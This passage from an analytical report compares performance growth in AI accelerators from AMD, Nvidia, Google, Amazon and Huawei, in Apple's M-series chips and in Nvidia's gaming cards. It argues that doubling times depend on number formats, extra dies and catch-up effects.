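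AMD has kept raising its FP16 speed per transistor, from 6.6 TFLOP/s per billion transistors in the MI250X to 13.6 in the MI355X and 15.7 in the MI455X, while Nvidia's has stayed near 12 since the H100. But AMD made room in the MI455X by cutting ordinary FP64 speed from 79 TFLOP/s to 5. It will instead serve scientific customers with the MI430X, which has up to 288 TFLOP/s of FP64 but less than a quarter of the MI455X's FP4 speed. Because the two chips belong to the same generation, comparing them shows fairly directly how much narrow-format speed a maker can gain by giving up wide formats.

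AMD also disputes Nvidia's case for replacing 64-bit circuits with emulation. According to Peddie, AMD researchers studied 47 set-ups of 11 scientific programs and benchmarks and concluded that the core physics and engineering codes need real 64-bit hardware. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question.

### Catch-up growth

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the top data-centre GPUs from Nvidia and AMD year by year. In 2017, Nvidia's was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16. In 2025, AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Over those eight years, AMD's speed therefore grew by a factor 5.7 times as large as Nvidia's (5.1 × 1.12).

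It is easier to see where this came from in doublings. If a follower closes a gap by a factor R, then

follower's doublings = leader's doublings + log₂ R

Nvidia's peak FP16 performance rose about 18-fold between the V100 and the B300, which is 4.2 doublings. AMD also closed its gap with Nvidia, which added 2.5 doublings for a total of 6.7. AMD's performance doubled about every 14 months and Nvidia's about every 23, but for most of that time AMD was building what Nvidia had already shown to be possible. Using AMD's rate as the pace of the technology would overstate that pace by more than half.

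AMD closed most of its gap with Nvidia in 2020, when it introduced matrix units with the MI100, three years after Nvidia introduced its own. AMD's FP16 peak rose from about 30 TFLOP/s to 185, or 6.3×, compared with Nvidia's 5.7× jump in 2017. AMD then followed Nvidia into sparsity and FP8 with the MI300X and into FP4 with the MI355X. A follower can copy such changes with less risk because the leader has already tested whether customers will use them and persuaded programmers to write software for them. According to xpu.pub, the MI455X's design draws on Nvidia's in places, which makes it easier for developers to switch.

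By this measure AMD had caught up by 2021, when its MI250X was about 1.2 times as fast as Nvidia's A100. Since then the two companies have traded the lead with almost every release, and AMD's MI455X is 1.26 times as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia's peak FP16 performance grew 13-fold in the 68 months from the A100 to Rubin. AMD's grew by the same factor in the 56 months from the MI250X to the MI455X. AMD's growth rate was higher only because its delay behind Nvidia shrank from 18 months for the MI250X to six for the MI455X. To shorten the delay by another 12 months, AMD would have to release its chips before Nvidia's.

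AMD's strength also depends on the number format. In the same MIT comparison for 2025, AMD led Nvidia by 63× in FP64, which Nvidia had almost entirely dropped from the B300, but trailed by 7× in FP32. Companies that catch up with Nvidia can also fall behind again. Intel's Max 1550 was about as fast in FP16 as the H100 in 2023, but Intel's next chip in the comparison was a much slower general-purpose design. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't expect AMD's gains to reduce Nvidia's market dominance much, partly because Nvidia's software is more efficient and more widely used.

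### Google and Amazon

Google's first TPU (tensor processing unit, a chip built mainly for matrix multiplication) was already running in 2015, two years before Nvidia's Tensor Cores. But Google was late to FP8, which it added only with Ironwood. It advertised Ironwood as ten times as fast as the v5p. Like AMD's 13.7×, that figure can be split into separate factors. Halving the bits per number contributed 2×, a second die another 2×, and faster dies the remaining 2.5×. At a fixed format, performance over the 23 months between the two chips doubled every 10 months per chip and every 17 months per die.

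The choice of starting point also makes Google's progress look faster. The v5p was only 1.7 times as fast as the v4, which Google unveiled in May 2021. Starting from the v4 lengthens the doubling time per package from 10 months to about 18. The v6e has lower memory bandwidth than the v5p because it belongs to a cheaper line of chips.

Since Ironwood, Google has split its line into separate chips for training and inference. It announced the 8t and 8i in April 2026 and the 8tx and 8i Max on 9 November. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts these as four new systems in a single year. That is a faster schedule than Nvidia's, but an update after seven months, like Nvidia's Ultra chips, is not really a new generation. Google put the 8t's peak at about 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4, compared with Ironwood's 4.6 in FP8. If the 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, it is only about 1.4×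 as fast as Ironwood in the same format, which implies a doubling time of more than two years.

Amazon's Trainium3 is the clearest example of a chip whose gain over its predecessor depends on the number format. Its peak FP8 speed is 2,517 TFLOP/s, 1.9× the 1,299 of Trainium2 a year earlier. At 16 bits the two chips are nearly equal in speed, even though Trainium3 uses a newer 3 nm process. Trainium3 can store numbers in 4 bits but calculates no faster with them than with 8-bit numbers. Amazon advertised a gain of up to 4.4× for the whole system, of which a factor of 2.25 came from putting 144 chips in each system instead of 64.

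Amazon has promised that Trainium4 will have at least three times Trainium3's FP8 performance and six times its FP4 performance. The FP4 gain is larger because Trainium3's FP4 speed is low, so it is another case of catch-up growth.

### Benchmark results

Few public tests compare two generations from the same maker under the same conditions. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's results for the MI325X, MI350X and MI355X on three tests in the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training. The MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X and more memory, so entries like these can separate the effects of new hardware and better software. Between earlier rounds, AMD had reported that the time to fine-tune Llama 2 70B fell from nearly 28 minutes on the MI300X to just over 10 on the MI355X. The MI355X was therefore about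 2.7× as fast, with 1.9× the peak FP16 speed, but it also benefited from later software.

In MLPerf Inference v6.1, AMD's entries ran on as many as 512 MI355X chips, according to Schilling. These results show that the chips work well in large groups, but they don't show that each chip has become faster. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, was not an official entry. AMD tested it in its own laboratory in October and measured 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The company claims this is up to 30% more than Nvidia's published v6.1 result for Rubin, which would put Rubin at about 16,400 tokens a second per GPU.

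Peddie cautions that AMD ran the test itself and used MLPerf's "Offline" mode, which measures total output but not how long each user waits. AMD's lead is also larger than the specifications suggest, since the MI455X's peak speed is only 15% higher than Rubin's in both FP8 and FP4. AMD had at least an extra month to tune its software after Nvidia's result came out, which may account for some of the difference. The result is still good evidence that the MI455X can reach much of its peak speed in practice, because otherwise it would not have come close to Rubin.

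Google (2026) published ten results in MLPerf Training v6.1, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Because Google ran both makers' chips, differences between the results are less likely to come from the engineers' skill. But the entries included only one generation of TPU, so they can't show how much TPUs improved from one generation to the next. Koparkar points out that only Nvidia's platform had results on every test in that round. A maker that enters selectively can leave out tests on which its chips do poorly.

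SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gave the first outside measurements of Ironwood's inference performance. The firm compared Ironwood in FP8 with Nvidia's B200 and B300. Their peak speeds are within 3% of Ironwood's, so any large difference must come from memory, links or software. SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood with the GB300 rack, but called this "apples to bananas" because the rack used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing replies and the TPUs did not.

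### Huawei without the newest factories

Huawei's situation is something like a natural experiment on premise 3. US export controls keep it from using TSMC's advanced processes and keep its Chinese supplier, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Its 910 chips use 7 nm-class processes, two full steps behind Rubin's 3 nm-class process. If better design alone could keep performance doubling, the performance of Huawei's chips should still be doubling.

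So far they don't. The 910C is essentially two 910B-class dies in one package, so its gain of 2.1–2.4× comes almost entirely from extra silicon. The newer 950PR is slower than the 910C by the US government's measure, which multiplies speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits. The 950PR scores 8,000 and the 910C about 12,500. The 950PR's headline speed is higher, at 1 PFLOP/s against 0.78, but it is measured in FP8, which the chip adds along with FP4, while the 910C's is in FP16. Nvidia's Rubin is about 17 times as fast as the 950PR in FP8.

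Huawei makes up for this with larger clusters. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's CloudMatrix system, with 384 of its 910C chips, reached 300 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells. CloudMatrix was 1.7 times as fast but used more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much power. For late 2026 Huawei planned a system with 8,192 of its 950DT chips that would reach about 8,000 PFLOP/s in FP8, over six times as much as a Rubin rack, with 114 times as many chips.

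A buyer who needs one very large machine may care only about its total performance. But Huawei lacks the factory output for this kind of growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. Using two dies per chip and thousands of chips per system makes the shortage worse.

The experiment is imperfect because export rules also restrict the fast memory Huawei can buy, and many dies in early 910C chips came from TSMC, which had made them for an intermediary. Huawei may also have accepted a lower peak speed in the 950PR to make more of them. Its published plan is to double FP8 speed every year after the 950DT, reaching 2 PFLOP/s in late 2027 and 4 PFLOP/s in late 2028. If Huawei achieves this without better manufacturing, premise 3 will look considerably stronger.

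### Makers ranked by doubling time

The ranking uses peak dense 16-bit performance per package, from each maker's oldest to newest chip in the table at the start of this section. For Nvidia, it runs from the H100 to Rubin. The order of the top two depends on the starting chip, since Google would fall behind AMD if its record began with the v4. The final column gives the FP8 doubling time for each maker's latest step, where both chips in that step support FP8.

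| Rank | Maker | Chips compared | 16-bit gain | Months between launches | 16-bit doubling time (months) | Latest FP8 doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | v5p to v7 | 5.0× | 23 | 10 | – |
| 2 | AMD | MI250X to MI455X | 13× | 56 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | Nvidia | H100 to Rubin | 4.0× | 40 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | Amazon | Trainium1 to Trainium3 | 3.5× | 38 | 21 | 13 |
| 5 | Huawei | 910B to 950PR | 1.3–1.6× | about 36 | about 55–90 | – |

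## Apple's chips from M1 to M6

Apple's chips don't come close to doubling in performance each generation. From the M1 of November 2020 to the M6 of August 2026, each generation on average made a single processor core 13% faster, all the cores together 21% faster and graphics 26% faster. Only the peak speed of AI arithmetic has grown nearly as fast as it has on Nvidia's chips. Apple says that speed has risen more than eightfold, or three doublings, but two of those doublings came at once, when Apple added matrix units to its graphics cores.

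Reviewers disagree about how much of an improvement the latest chip, the M6, is. AppleInsider's *First M6 benchmarks reveal how much raw power the Mac mini has* (2026) said Moore's law was dead but promised buyers a "massive and noticeable boost". MacRumors' *M5 vs. M6 Chip Buyer's Guide* (2026) called the M6 "a broad but fairly modest upgrade", and Engadget's *Apple M6 vs M5* advised nearly all M5 owners not to replace their computers.

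### Parts that improve at different rates

An Apple chip combines several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon, and each has its own rate of progress.

The processor (CPU) cores run ordinary programs. Some programs split their work into many threads that run simultaneously on different cores, while others have one long task that a single core must finish. Test suites therefore report both single-core and multi-core scores. Snell (2026) explains in *M6 Mac mini review* that Apple now has three types of core. Super cores are the fastest on a single task, performance cores handle heavy work spread over many threads, and efficiency cores run background jobs on little power.

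MacRumors lists super cores as new in the M6 and credits the M5 with four performance cores, which matches Apple's announcement of the M5 (Apple, 2025). Apple later reclassified the M5 family's cores into three types and renamed the M5's four fastest cores super cores, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *CPU core frequencies updated for all current Apple silicon Macs* (2026). The M6 therefore has two fewer of the fastest cores than the M5, and four mid-sized cores that the M5 lacks.

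The graphics (GPU) cores draw images and run AI models. Since the M5, each core has contained a matrix unit, which Apple calls a Neural Accelerator. The Neural Engine, a separate block, runs trained AI models using little power. All these parts share one pool of memory, so memory bandwidth can limit any of them.

The table shows the basic version of each chip. The scores are from Geekbench 6, which times a set of everyday tasks, and a chip that scores twice as high is twice as fast.

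| Chip | Announced | Process | CPU cores (fastest + others) | GPU cores | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Single-core score | Multi-core score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | November 2020 | 5 nm | 4 + 4 | 8 | 68 | 2,367 | 8,441 |
| M2 | June 2022 | 5 nm | 4 + 4 | 10 | 100 | 2,643 | 9,792 |
| M3 | October 2023 | 3 nm | 4 + 4 | 10 | 100 | 3,055 | 11,676 |
| M4 | May 2024 | 3 nm | 4 + 6 | 10 | 120 | 3,791 | 14,605 |
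| M5 | October 2025 | 3 nm | 4 + 6 | 10 | 153 | 4,168 | 16,934 |
| M6 | August 2026 | 2 nm | 2 + 10 | 12 | 170 | 4,617 | 20,891 |

The scores are averages of users' results from EveryMac.com's *Mac Desktop Benchmarks (Apple Silicon)* (2026) and, for the M5, from its *All Current Mac Benchmarks* (2026). The M5 result comes from the MacBook Air, which has no fan, so its multi-core score may be slightly low. MacRumors' *How Fast is Apple's M5 Chip?* reported an early result of 17,862 for the MacBook Pro, which has a fan.

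Apple has released a new M-series chip every 14 months on average, and MacRumors expects the M7 in the first half of 2027. Apple's generations are therefore not getting longer, as premise 2 requires, but they now include fewer versions of the chip. Apple plans no Pro, Max or Ultra version of the M6, according to a Bloomberg report cited by MacRumors, so buyers of its faster computers would skip this generation.

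### Doubling times since the M1

*Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* (2026) gives scores for the M1 and M6 in Geekbench 7, a newer version that also tests graphics. Scores from different versions of Geekbench aren't comparable, so the next table uses only Geekbench 7. Its last two rows are Apple's own figures (Apple, 2026).

| Measure | M6 compared with M1 | Average gain per generation | Doubling time (years) |
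|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core | 1.83× | 13% | 6.6 |
| Multi-core | 2.56× | 21% | 4.3 |
| Graphics | 3.14× | 26% | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5× | 20% | 4.4 |
| Peak AI compute of the graphics cores | over 8× | 52% | 1.9 |

Even in graphics, Apple needed three generations for each doubling. Other tests give somewhat different rates, but all are well short of doubling each generation. In Cinebench 2026, which renders 3D scenes, the M6 is 1.97 times as fast as the M1 on one core and 3.3 times as fast on all cores, so the doubling times are 5.9 and 3.4 years. According to MacRumors, Apple says the M6 does Excel spreadsheet calculations up to 2.3 times as fast as the M1, a doubling every 4.8 years.

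About two-thirds of the single-core gain, measured in doublings, came from a faster clock. The Eclectic Light Company lists the top clock speed as 3.2 GHz for the M1 and 4.6 GHz for the M5, and EveryMac.com gives 4.8 GHz for the M6. The M6's clock is therefore 1.5 times as fast as the M1's, while each core does only about 1.2 times as much work per cycle. Clock speed growth has slowed too, from about 0.4 GHz in each of the first three steps to 0.1 and 0.2 GHz in the last two.

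Apple's transistor counts have also grown slowly. Apple reported 16 billion transistors for the M1 and 28 billion for the M4, an increase of 1.75× in three and a half years, or a doubling every 4.3 years. Multi-core performance rose by nearly the same factor, 1.73×, over those generations. The transistor counts are good evidence for the opposing argument's first premise, that the number of transistors in a typical processor no longer doubles every two years.

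### The step from M5 to M6

In Geekbench 7, the M6 is 10% faster than the M5 on one core, 22% faster on all cores and 23% faster in graphics. Apple announced the M6 ten months after the M5. At this pace, multi-core and graphics performance would double in about three years and single-core performance in more than six. Snell measured an 11% single-core gain and called it slightly below average for the M series.

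Most of the larger gains came from adding cores. The M6 has 12 graphics cores instead of 10, or 20% more, and its graphics score per core rose only about 2%. Apple claims nearly 30% more peak AI compute from the graphics cores, which is about 8% per core. The multi-core score also rose about in proportion to the number of CPU cores, though a per-core comparison is harder because Apple changed the mix of cores.

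Adding cores can be a real technical gain if the extra circuits don't take extra silicon. The M6 is Apple's first chip on TSMC's 2 nm process, and Apple says the chip has more transistors on a smaller die. That matches premise 3 better than Nvidia's move to two dies did. The Mac mini's starting price has still risen, from $599 for the M4 model in 2024 to $899 now. Snell blames the increase mainly on AI companies' demand for memory and processors.

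Some M6 buyers get less than the advertised improvement in memory bandwidth. Notebookcheck gives the chip's bandwidth as 153 to 170 GB/s, depending on how much memory the computer has. Readers commenting on MacRumors' guide say only the 24 GB and 32 GB models reach 170 GB/s. If so, the 16 GB model has no more bandwidth than the M5.

### New circuits, copies and changes in counting

Several of Apple's announcements do contain a doubling or more.

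| Announcement | Where the increase came from | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| M5 has over 4× the peak AI compute of the M4 | A matrix unit in each graphics core | New circuits |
| M6 has up to 2× the Neural Engine compute of earlier chips | Two Neural Engines instead of one | Duplicated circuits |
| M5 Ultra has four dies, where the M3 Ultra had two | Each half of the chip is now two dies | Mostly a change in counting |
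| M4's Neural Engine does 38 trillion operations per second, the M3's 18 trillion | Probably 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Probably a change in counting |

**The M5's matrix units.** Apple said that the M5 had over four times the M4's peak AI compute and over six times the M1's. These figures suggest that the peak rose only about 1.5-fold in the three and a half years from the M1 to the M4. It then quadrupled with the M5 and rose by nearly 30% with the M6. Without the M5's jump, the gain since the M1 would be about twofold instead of eightfold, and the doubling time would be almost six years instead of under two.

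This is another case of catch-up growth, since Nvidia had introduced its Tensor Cores eight years earlier. The rest of the M5 improved much less. Apple claimed up to 30% faster graphics, or 45% in programs that use ray tracing (a method of simulating light), up to 15% faster multi-core performance, and nearly 30% more memory bandwidth.

The new circuits speed up only some real work. According to MacRumors, Apple measured the M6 as up to 4.8 times as fast as the M4 at reading a language model's prompt, close to the 5.2× implied by the two claimed increases in peak speed (4 × 1.3). Writing the reply depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which rose from 120 GB/s on the M4 to 170 GB/s on the M6. A model with 8 billion weights in FP8 takes up 8 GB, so the M4 can write at most 15 tokens a second and the M6 at most 21, a gain of 1.4×. Users will therefore notice the new circuits far more when they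 ask for a short answer about a long document than when they ask for a long story.

**The M6's two Neural Engines.** The M5 has one 16-core Neural Engine, and the M6 has two. Apple says its system software can use both at once, so programs may run models faster without any changes. Each engine's peak speed seems to be unchanged, since a second engine would be enough to explain Apple's "up to 2x" figure. Apple didn't give the pair's speed in operations per second or specify a number format.

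9to5Mac's *Apple launches next-gen Apple Silicon chips* reports that the M6 processes the FP8 number format in hardware, while the M5 had to use software. The extra cores account for most of the nearly 30% increase in AI compute that Apple claims, so that figure probably doesn't include the gain from FP8. If Apple switches to FP8 for its next comparison, it could announce another doubling that is partly due to the format.

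**The M5 Ultra's four dies.** Apple builds its Ultra chips by joining two Max chips. The M3 Max was a single die, but the M5 Max has two, so the M5 Ultra has four dies where the M3 Ultra had two. The total amount of circuitry did not double with the number of dies. Both the M3 Ultra and the M5 Ultra have up to 80 graphics cores, and the number of processor cores rose only from 32 to 36.

*Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* reports that the M5 Ultra, released about 17 months after the M3 Ultra, is 32% faster in multi-core work and 39% faster in graphics. MacRumors' *M5 Ultra and M6 Chip Benchmark Results Reveal Graphics Performance* (2026) reported a graphics lead of up to 59%, but that was an early result from before the chip went on sale, and the later average nearly matches the 40% Apple claims. The M5 Ultra's one large gain is in peak AI compute, which Apple says is up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's.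 Both chips have the same number of graphics cores, so most of that gain must come from the new matrix units.

The M5 Ultra has twice the silicon of the M5 Max, a chip of the same generation, and 36 processor cores instead of 18. By EveryMac.com's averages, its multi-core score is 29% higher in Geekbench 6 and 49% higher in Geekbench 7. Both gains are far below 100% because many of the tasks don't divide neatly among 36 cores. AI training divides much more easily, so Nvidia gains more than Apple from each added die.

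Apple's quoted speeds for the Neural Engine were 11 trillion operations per second for the M1, 15.8 trillion for the M2, 18 trillion for the M3 and 38 trillion for the M4. The doubling from the M3 to the M4, which launched six months later, may overstate the improvement, because Apple had already quoted 35 trillion for the A17 Pro, an iPhone chip launched a few weeks before the M3. The A17 Pro and the M3 both used a 3 nm process and a 16-core Neural Engine, so it would be odd for the M3's to be half as fast.

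The most likely explanation is that Apple quoted the M3's speed for 16-bit numbers and the other two for 8-bit numbers. The M3 may also have had an older engine than the A17 Pro, in which case new 8-bit circuits would explain part of the jump. Apple didn't state the number format for its headline figures, so they can't confirm either explanation. If the M4's figure is for 8-bit numbers, its 16-bit equivalent would be about 19 trillion at the usual ratio, only 6% above the M3's. The doubling time from the M1 to the M4 would then be 4.4 years instead of just under two.

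Charts based on published specifications can easily hide a change of format. *M-Series Generational Gains*, a hobbyist's website, plots Neural Engine figures next to processor and graphics scores. It labels each bar with its gain over the previous generation, so a change of format would look like a faster chip.

### Early and recent M-series gains

Whether performance growth in the M series has slowed depends on where the comparison divides earlier chips from later ones. The figures below use the Geekbench 6 scores and announcement dates from the first table.

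| Period | Length (months) | Single-core gain | Single-core doubling time (years) | Multi-core gain | Multi-core doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M3 | 36 | 1.29× | 8.1 | 1.38× | 6.4 |
| M3 to M6 | 34 | 1.51× | 4.7 | 1.79× | 3.4 |
| M1 to M4 | 42 | 1.60× | 5.1 | 1.73× | 4.4 |
| M4 to M6 | 28 | 1.22× | 8.1 | 1.43× | 4.5 |

Single-core progress sped up a great deal if the dividing line is the M3, but slowed by about as much if it is the M4. The M4 was 24% faster than the M3 on one core, the largest gain of the series, and Apple announced it only six months after the M3, so whichever period includes that step looks fast.

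The gap is short partly because Apple first released the M4 in an iPad and didn't sell Macs with the chip until November 2024. Based on Mac release dates, the single-core doubling time was 5.9 years from the M1 to the M4 and 6.6 years from the M4 to the M6. That difference is too small to show a slowdown.

Growth in multi-core and graphics performance has not slowed either. Apple Silicon Games' *Mac mini* (2026) lists Geekbench 7 graphics scores of about 27,300 for the M1 and 51,800 for the M4, a rate of doubling about every 3.8 years. The M6 scores 89,357, so the rate since the M4 has been a doubling about every 2.9 years. Part of the recent gain comes from the M6's two extra graphics cores.

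From the M1 to the M4, the larger chips improved faster than the basic ones. AppleInsider's *Generation gaps* found that the M4 beat the M1 by 70% in multi-core tests, while the M4 Pro beat the M1 Pro by 84% and the M4 Max beat the M1 Max by 111%. The Max chips came out three years apart, so their performance more than doubled in three years, which is Apple's best result for ordinary processor work. That took three generations and an increase from 10 cores to 16. The Pro chips lagged in the M3 generation, when the M3 Pro was only 24% faster than the M1 Pro but the basic M3 was 39% faster than the M1.

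### The iPhone's longer record

Single-core progress seems to have slowed around 2020, judging by Geekbench 6 scores for the A-series chips in iPhones, which go back further than the M series. The A10 and A16 scores each come from one user's result in Geekbench's public database, so they are less reliable than the averages for Macs. The A18 Pro score is EveryMac.com's average for the MacBook Neo, a laptop that uses this phone chip.

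| Chip | Year | Single-core score | Doubling time since the chip above (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2016 | 879 | – |
| A14 | 2020 | about 2,200 (estimate) | 3.0 |
| A16 | 2022 | 2,540 | 9.6 |
| A18 Pro | 2024 | 3,487 | 4.4 |

The A14 estimate is based on the M1's score and assumes that the score is proportional to clock speed. Both chips have the same fast cores, which run at 3.0 GHz in the A14 and 3.2 GHz in the M1. The estimate may be too high, because Geekbench lists a score of only 2,145 for the next year's chip, the A15, in an iPad mini, although it ran at a reduced 2.9 GHz there.

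On these figures, the doubling time for single-core performance was three years from 2016 to 2020 and six years from 2020 to 2024. If the true A14 score is 10% lower, the doubling times become 3.4 and 4.9 years, still a clear slowdown. Splitting the data at the A16 instead would hide almost all of the slowdown, giving doubling times of 3.9 years before and 4.4 after, because the years of very slow growth from 2020 to 2022 would count as part of the early period.

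Graphics performance in Apple's phone chips has grown more steadily, though there is less data on it. In results that users uploaded to Geekbench in 2025, the 2019 A13 scored 13,958 and the 2024 A18 Pro scored 33,082, which is equivalent to doubling every four years. The best of several results for the A19 Pro, released a year later, was 38,306, or 16% higher.

The M series began in 2020, just after the fastest part of this record. By then, the rate of improvement in Apple's cores had already fallen by about half, and it has stayed at roughly that level since. The lack of a clear slowdown between the M1 and the M6 therefore doesn't show that Apple has kept up its earlier pace.

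## Gaming cards and other consumer processors

Nvidia also sells graphics cards for gamers, under the name GeForce, and comparing its two product lines helps show how much a firm's rate of progress depends on the market. The best gaming card of 2022 was 73% faster than its predecessor, but the next one, released in January 2025, was only 27% faster, a pace that would double performance in almost seven years. Recent desktop processors from Intel and AMD have gained even less.

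### The RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090

Reviewers compare gaming cards by frame rate, the number of images a card draws each second. The gains below come from TechSpot, a hardware review site that tested 17 games at 4K, a resolution of about 8 million pixels. The frame rates exclude generated frames.

| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 2020 | October 2022 | January 2025 |
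| Price | $1,499 | $1,599 | $1,999 |
| Rated power | 350 W | 450 W | 575 W |
| Chip area | 628 mm² | 609 mm² | 744 mm² |
| Transistors | 28 billion | 76 billion | 92 billion |
| Gain over previous card | – | 73% | 27% |
| Doubling time | – | 2.6 years | 6.7 years |

The 4090 gained so much because Nvidia moved from a Samsung 8 nm process to a TSMC 5 nm one, which fitted 2.7 times as many transistors on a slightly smaller chip. The 5090 uses the same process as the 4090, so Nvidia made the chip 22% larger and let it draw 28% more power. Speed per square millimetre rose by only about 4%.

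Other reviewers measured slightly larger gains for the 5090. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5090 Review* found 29% across 12 games, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* found 35%, a gain that would shorten the doubling time to 5.3 years. The gain varied more between games than between reviewers, ranging from 7% in Starfield to 42% in S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2 in TechSpot's 4K tests. At the lower resolution of 1440p, the average gain was only 12%, because the computer's main processor often couldn't prepare frames fast enough.

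TechPowerUp judges Nvidia by the rule "twice the performance every second generation", which is much weaker than doubling every generation. The 5090 met this standard, with twice the frame rate of the 3090 Ti, a faster version of the 3090. The cheaper 5080 and 5070, released around the same time, did not.

### The mid-priced cards

TechSpot also tested four generations of Nvidia's 70-class cards, which cost about a third as much as the top cards. The table uses TechSpot's results at 1440p with low to medium settings, because the two oldest cards ran out of memory in one game at the highest settings.

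| Card | Launch | Price | Rated power | Chip area | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2070 | October 2018 | $499 | 175 W | 445 mm² | – | – |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | $499 | 220 W | 392 mm² | 59% | 3.0 years |
| RTX 4070 | April 2023 | $599 | 200 W | 294 mm² | 27% | 7.1 years |
| RTX 5070 | March 2025 | $549 | 250 W | 263 mm² | 20% | 7.2 years |

The newest of the mid-priced gaming cards is 2.4 times as fast as the oldest, a doubling time of five years. Its chip is also 41% smaller, so speed per square millimetre rose about fourfold, doubling roughly every three years. Total speed therefore understates how much the technology in these cards improved, whereas it overstates the improvement in Nvidia's data-centre chips because they gained some of their speed from extra silicon.

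The latest generation's performance gain again came with higher power use. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Founders Edition Review* measured a 22% gain over the 4070 and a 19% rise in power use while gaming. It attributed the similar size of the two increases to the unchanged manufacturing process.

### Frame generation

Nvidia nevertheless advertised the 5090 as "2X Faster Than The GeForce RTX 4090". The claim depends on frame generation, one of a set of AI features called DLSS. The card draws two frames normally, and an AI model estimates the motion between them and inserts predicted frames in the gap.

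The 4090 can insert one extra frame for each frame it draws, for a total of two. At launch, the 5090 could insert three, for a total of four. At those settings, the 5090 displays twice as many frames per second as the 4090 even if both cards draw equally fast.

The fourfold mode doesn't make the game itself run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 review* explains that a game showing 160 frames a second in this mode reads the mouse and keyboard only 40 times a second. The card also has to finish the next real frame before it can show the generated frames in between, which adds some delay.

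Nvidia also switched number formats in an AI test, comparing FP8 on the old generation with FP4 on the new, according to footnotes cited in Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5090 is twice as fast as RTX 4090*. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 Series raw performance confirmed by NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia later put the 5090's gain at 30% in results without the new frame generation. That is in line with the independent tests.

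Nvidia's bolder claim was that the $549 RTX 5070 matched the RTX 4090. HotHardware's *Watch How NVIDIA’s GeForce RTX 5070 Beats An RTX 4090* describes a demonstration in which the 5070 displayed 235 frames a second in the game Marvel Rivals and the 4090 displayed 180. If the 5070 used the fourfold mode, it drew only about 59 of those 235 frames. Nvidia told PC Gamer that this game was an unusually favourable case.

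Nvidia argues that these frames should count because AI is now a normal part of drawing an image. Huang has described the method as computing one pixel and inferring the other 32. In the launch announcement, he called the combination of AI and ray tracing the most important advance in computer graphics since programmable shading 25 years earlier. On this view, a card that gives the player smoother motion is faster, regardless of how it produces the images.

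Some reviewers largely agree. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 FE review* considered the gain without frame generation incremental, but highly praised the feature and said that "fake frames" don't matter in play. TechPowerUp found that frame generation made a game running at 40 or 50 frames a second look as smooth as one running at over 150, with little added delay. It warned that even with the feature, a game running at 15 would look smooth but still respond slowly. TechSpot, however, calls the feature frame smoothing and considers its use in speed comparisons misleading.

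Frame generation benefits many players, but displayed frames are a poor measure of a chip's progress. Nvidia has since added a mode that inserts up to five frames, according to its *GeForce RTX 50 Series* page. If we count displayed frames, as Nvidia originally did, a software update could have made the same 5090 up to 1.5 times as fast.

### Why the gaming and data-centre lines diverge

The 5090 and the B200 are both Blackwell chips, and each uses the same class of manufacturing process as its predecessor, so it is fairly easy to see where the two product lines differ.

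| | RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Peak speed of ordinary FP32 units | 1.27× | 1.1× |
| Peak FP8 speed of matrix units | 1.27× | 2.3× |
| Peak speed in narrowest format (FP8 to FP4) | 2.5× | 4.5× |

At FP8, the gaming chip gained more per die than the B200, which gained less than 1.2×. The data-centre line pulled ahead because Nvidia added a second die and because it benefited more from the narrower number format, but games can make little use of either.

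Games mostly use ordinary FP32 units to calculate the positions of objects, the paths of light and the colours of surfaces. Four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, are far too coarse for these calculations and help only with AI features such as DLSS. The 5090 has 33% more FP32 units than the 4090 but a slightly lower clock speed, so its FP32 peak is 27% higher, exactly the gain TechSpot measured.

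On ordinary units, Nvidia's gaming cards and data-centre chips have improved at about the same rate. The FP32 peak of the top gaming card rose from about 36 TFLOP/s on the 3090 to 105 on the 5090, doubling every 33 months, which is also the average for the data-centre chips since 2016. Frame rates grew more slowly because memory speed also limits games, as it does language models. The 4090 had 2.3 times the FP32 peak of the 3090 but only 8% more memory bandwidth, although a much larger on-chip cache made up for some of this.

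Even in AI work, the 5090's gain over the 4090 depends on the task. Signal65's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Performance Analysis* found that the newer card was 29% faster at running language models and 75% faster at generating images in FP8.

Gamers also tolerate less cost and heat than data centres do. A second large die would greatly increase the price of a card that already costs $2,000, and most players, unlike data centres, couldn't recover the expense by selling the card's output. As TechPowerUp points out, all of the 5090's 575 W ends up as heat in the player's room. AMD's latest data-centre chip uses more than 2 kW, which is more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply.

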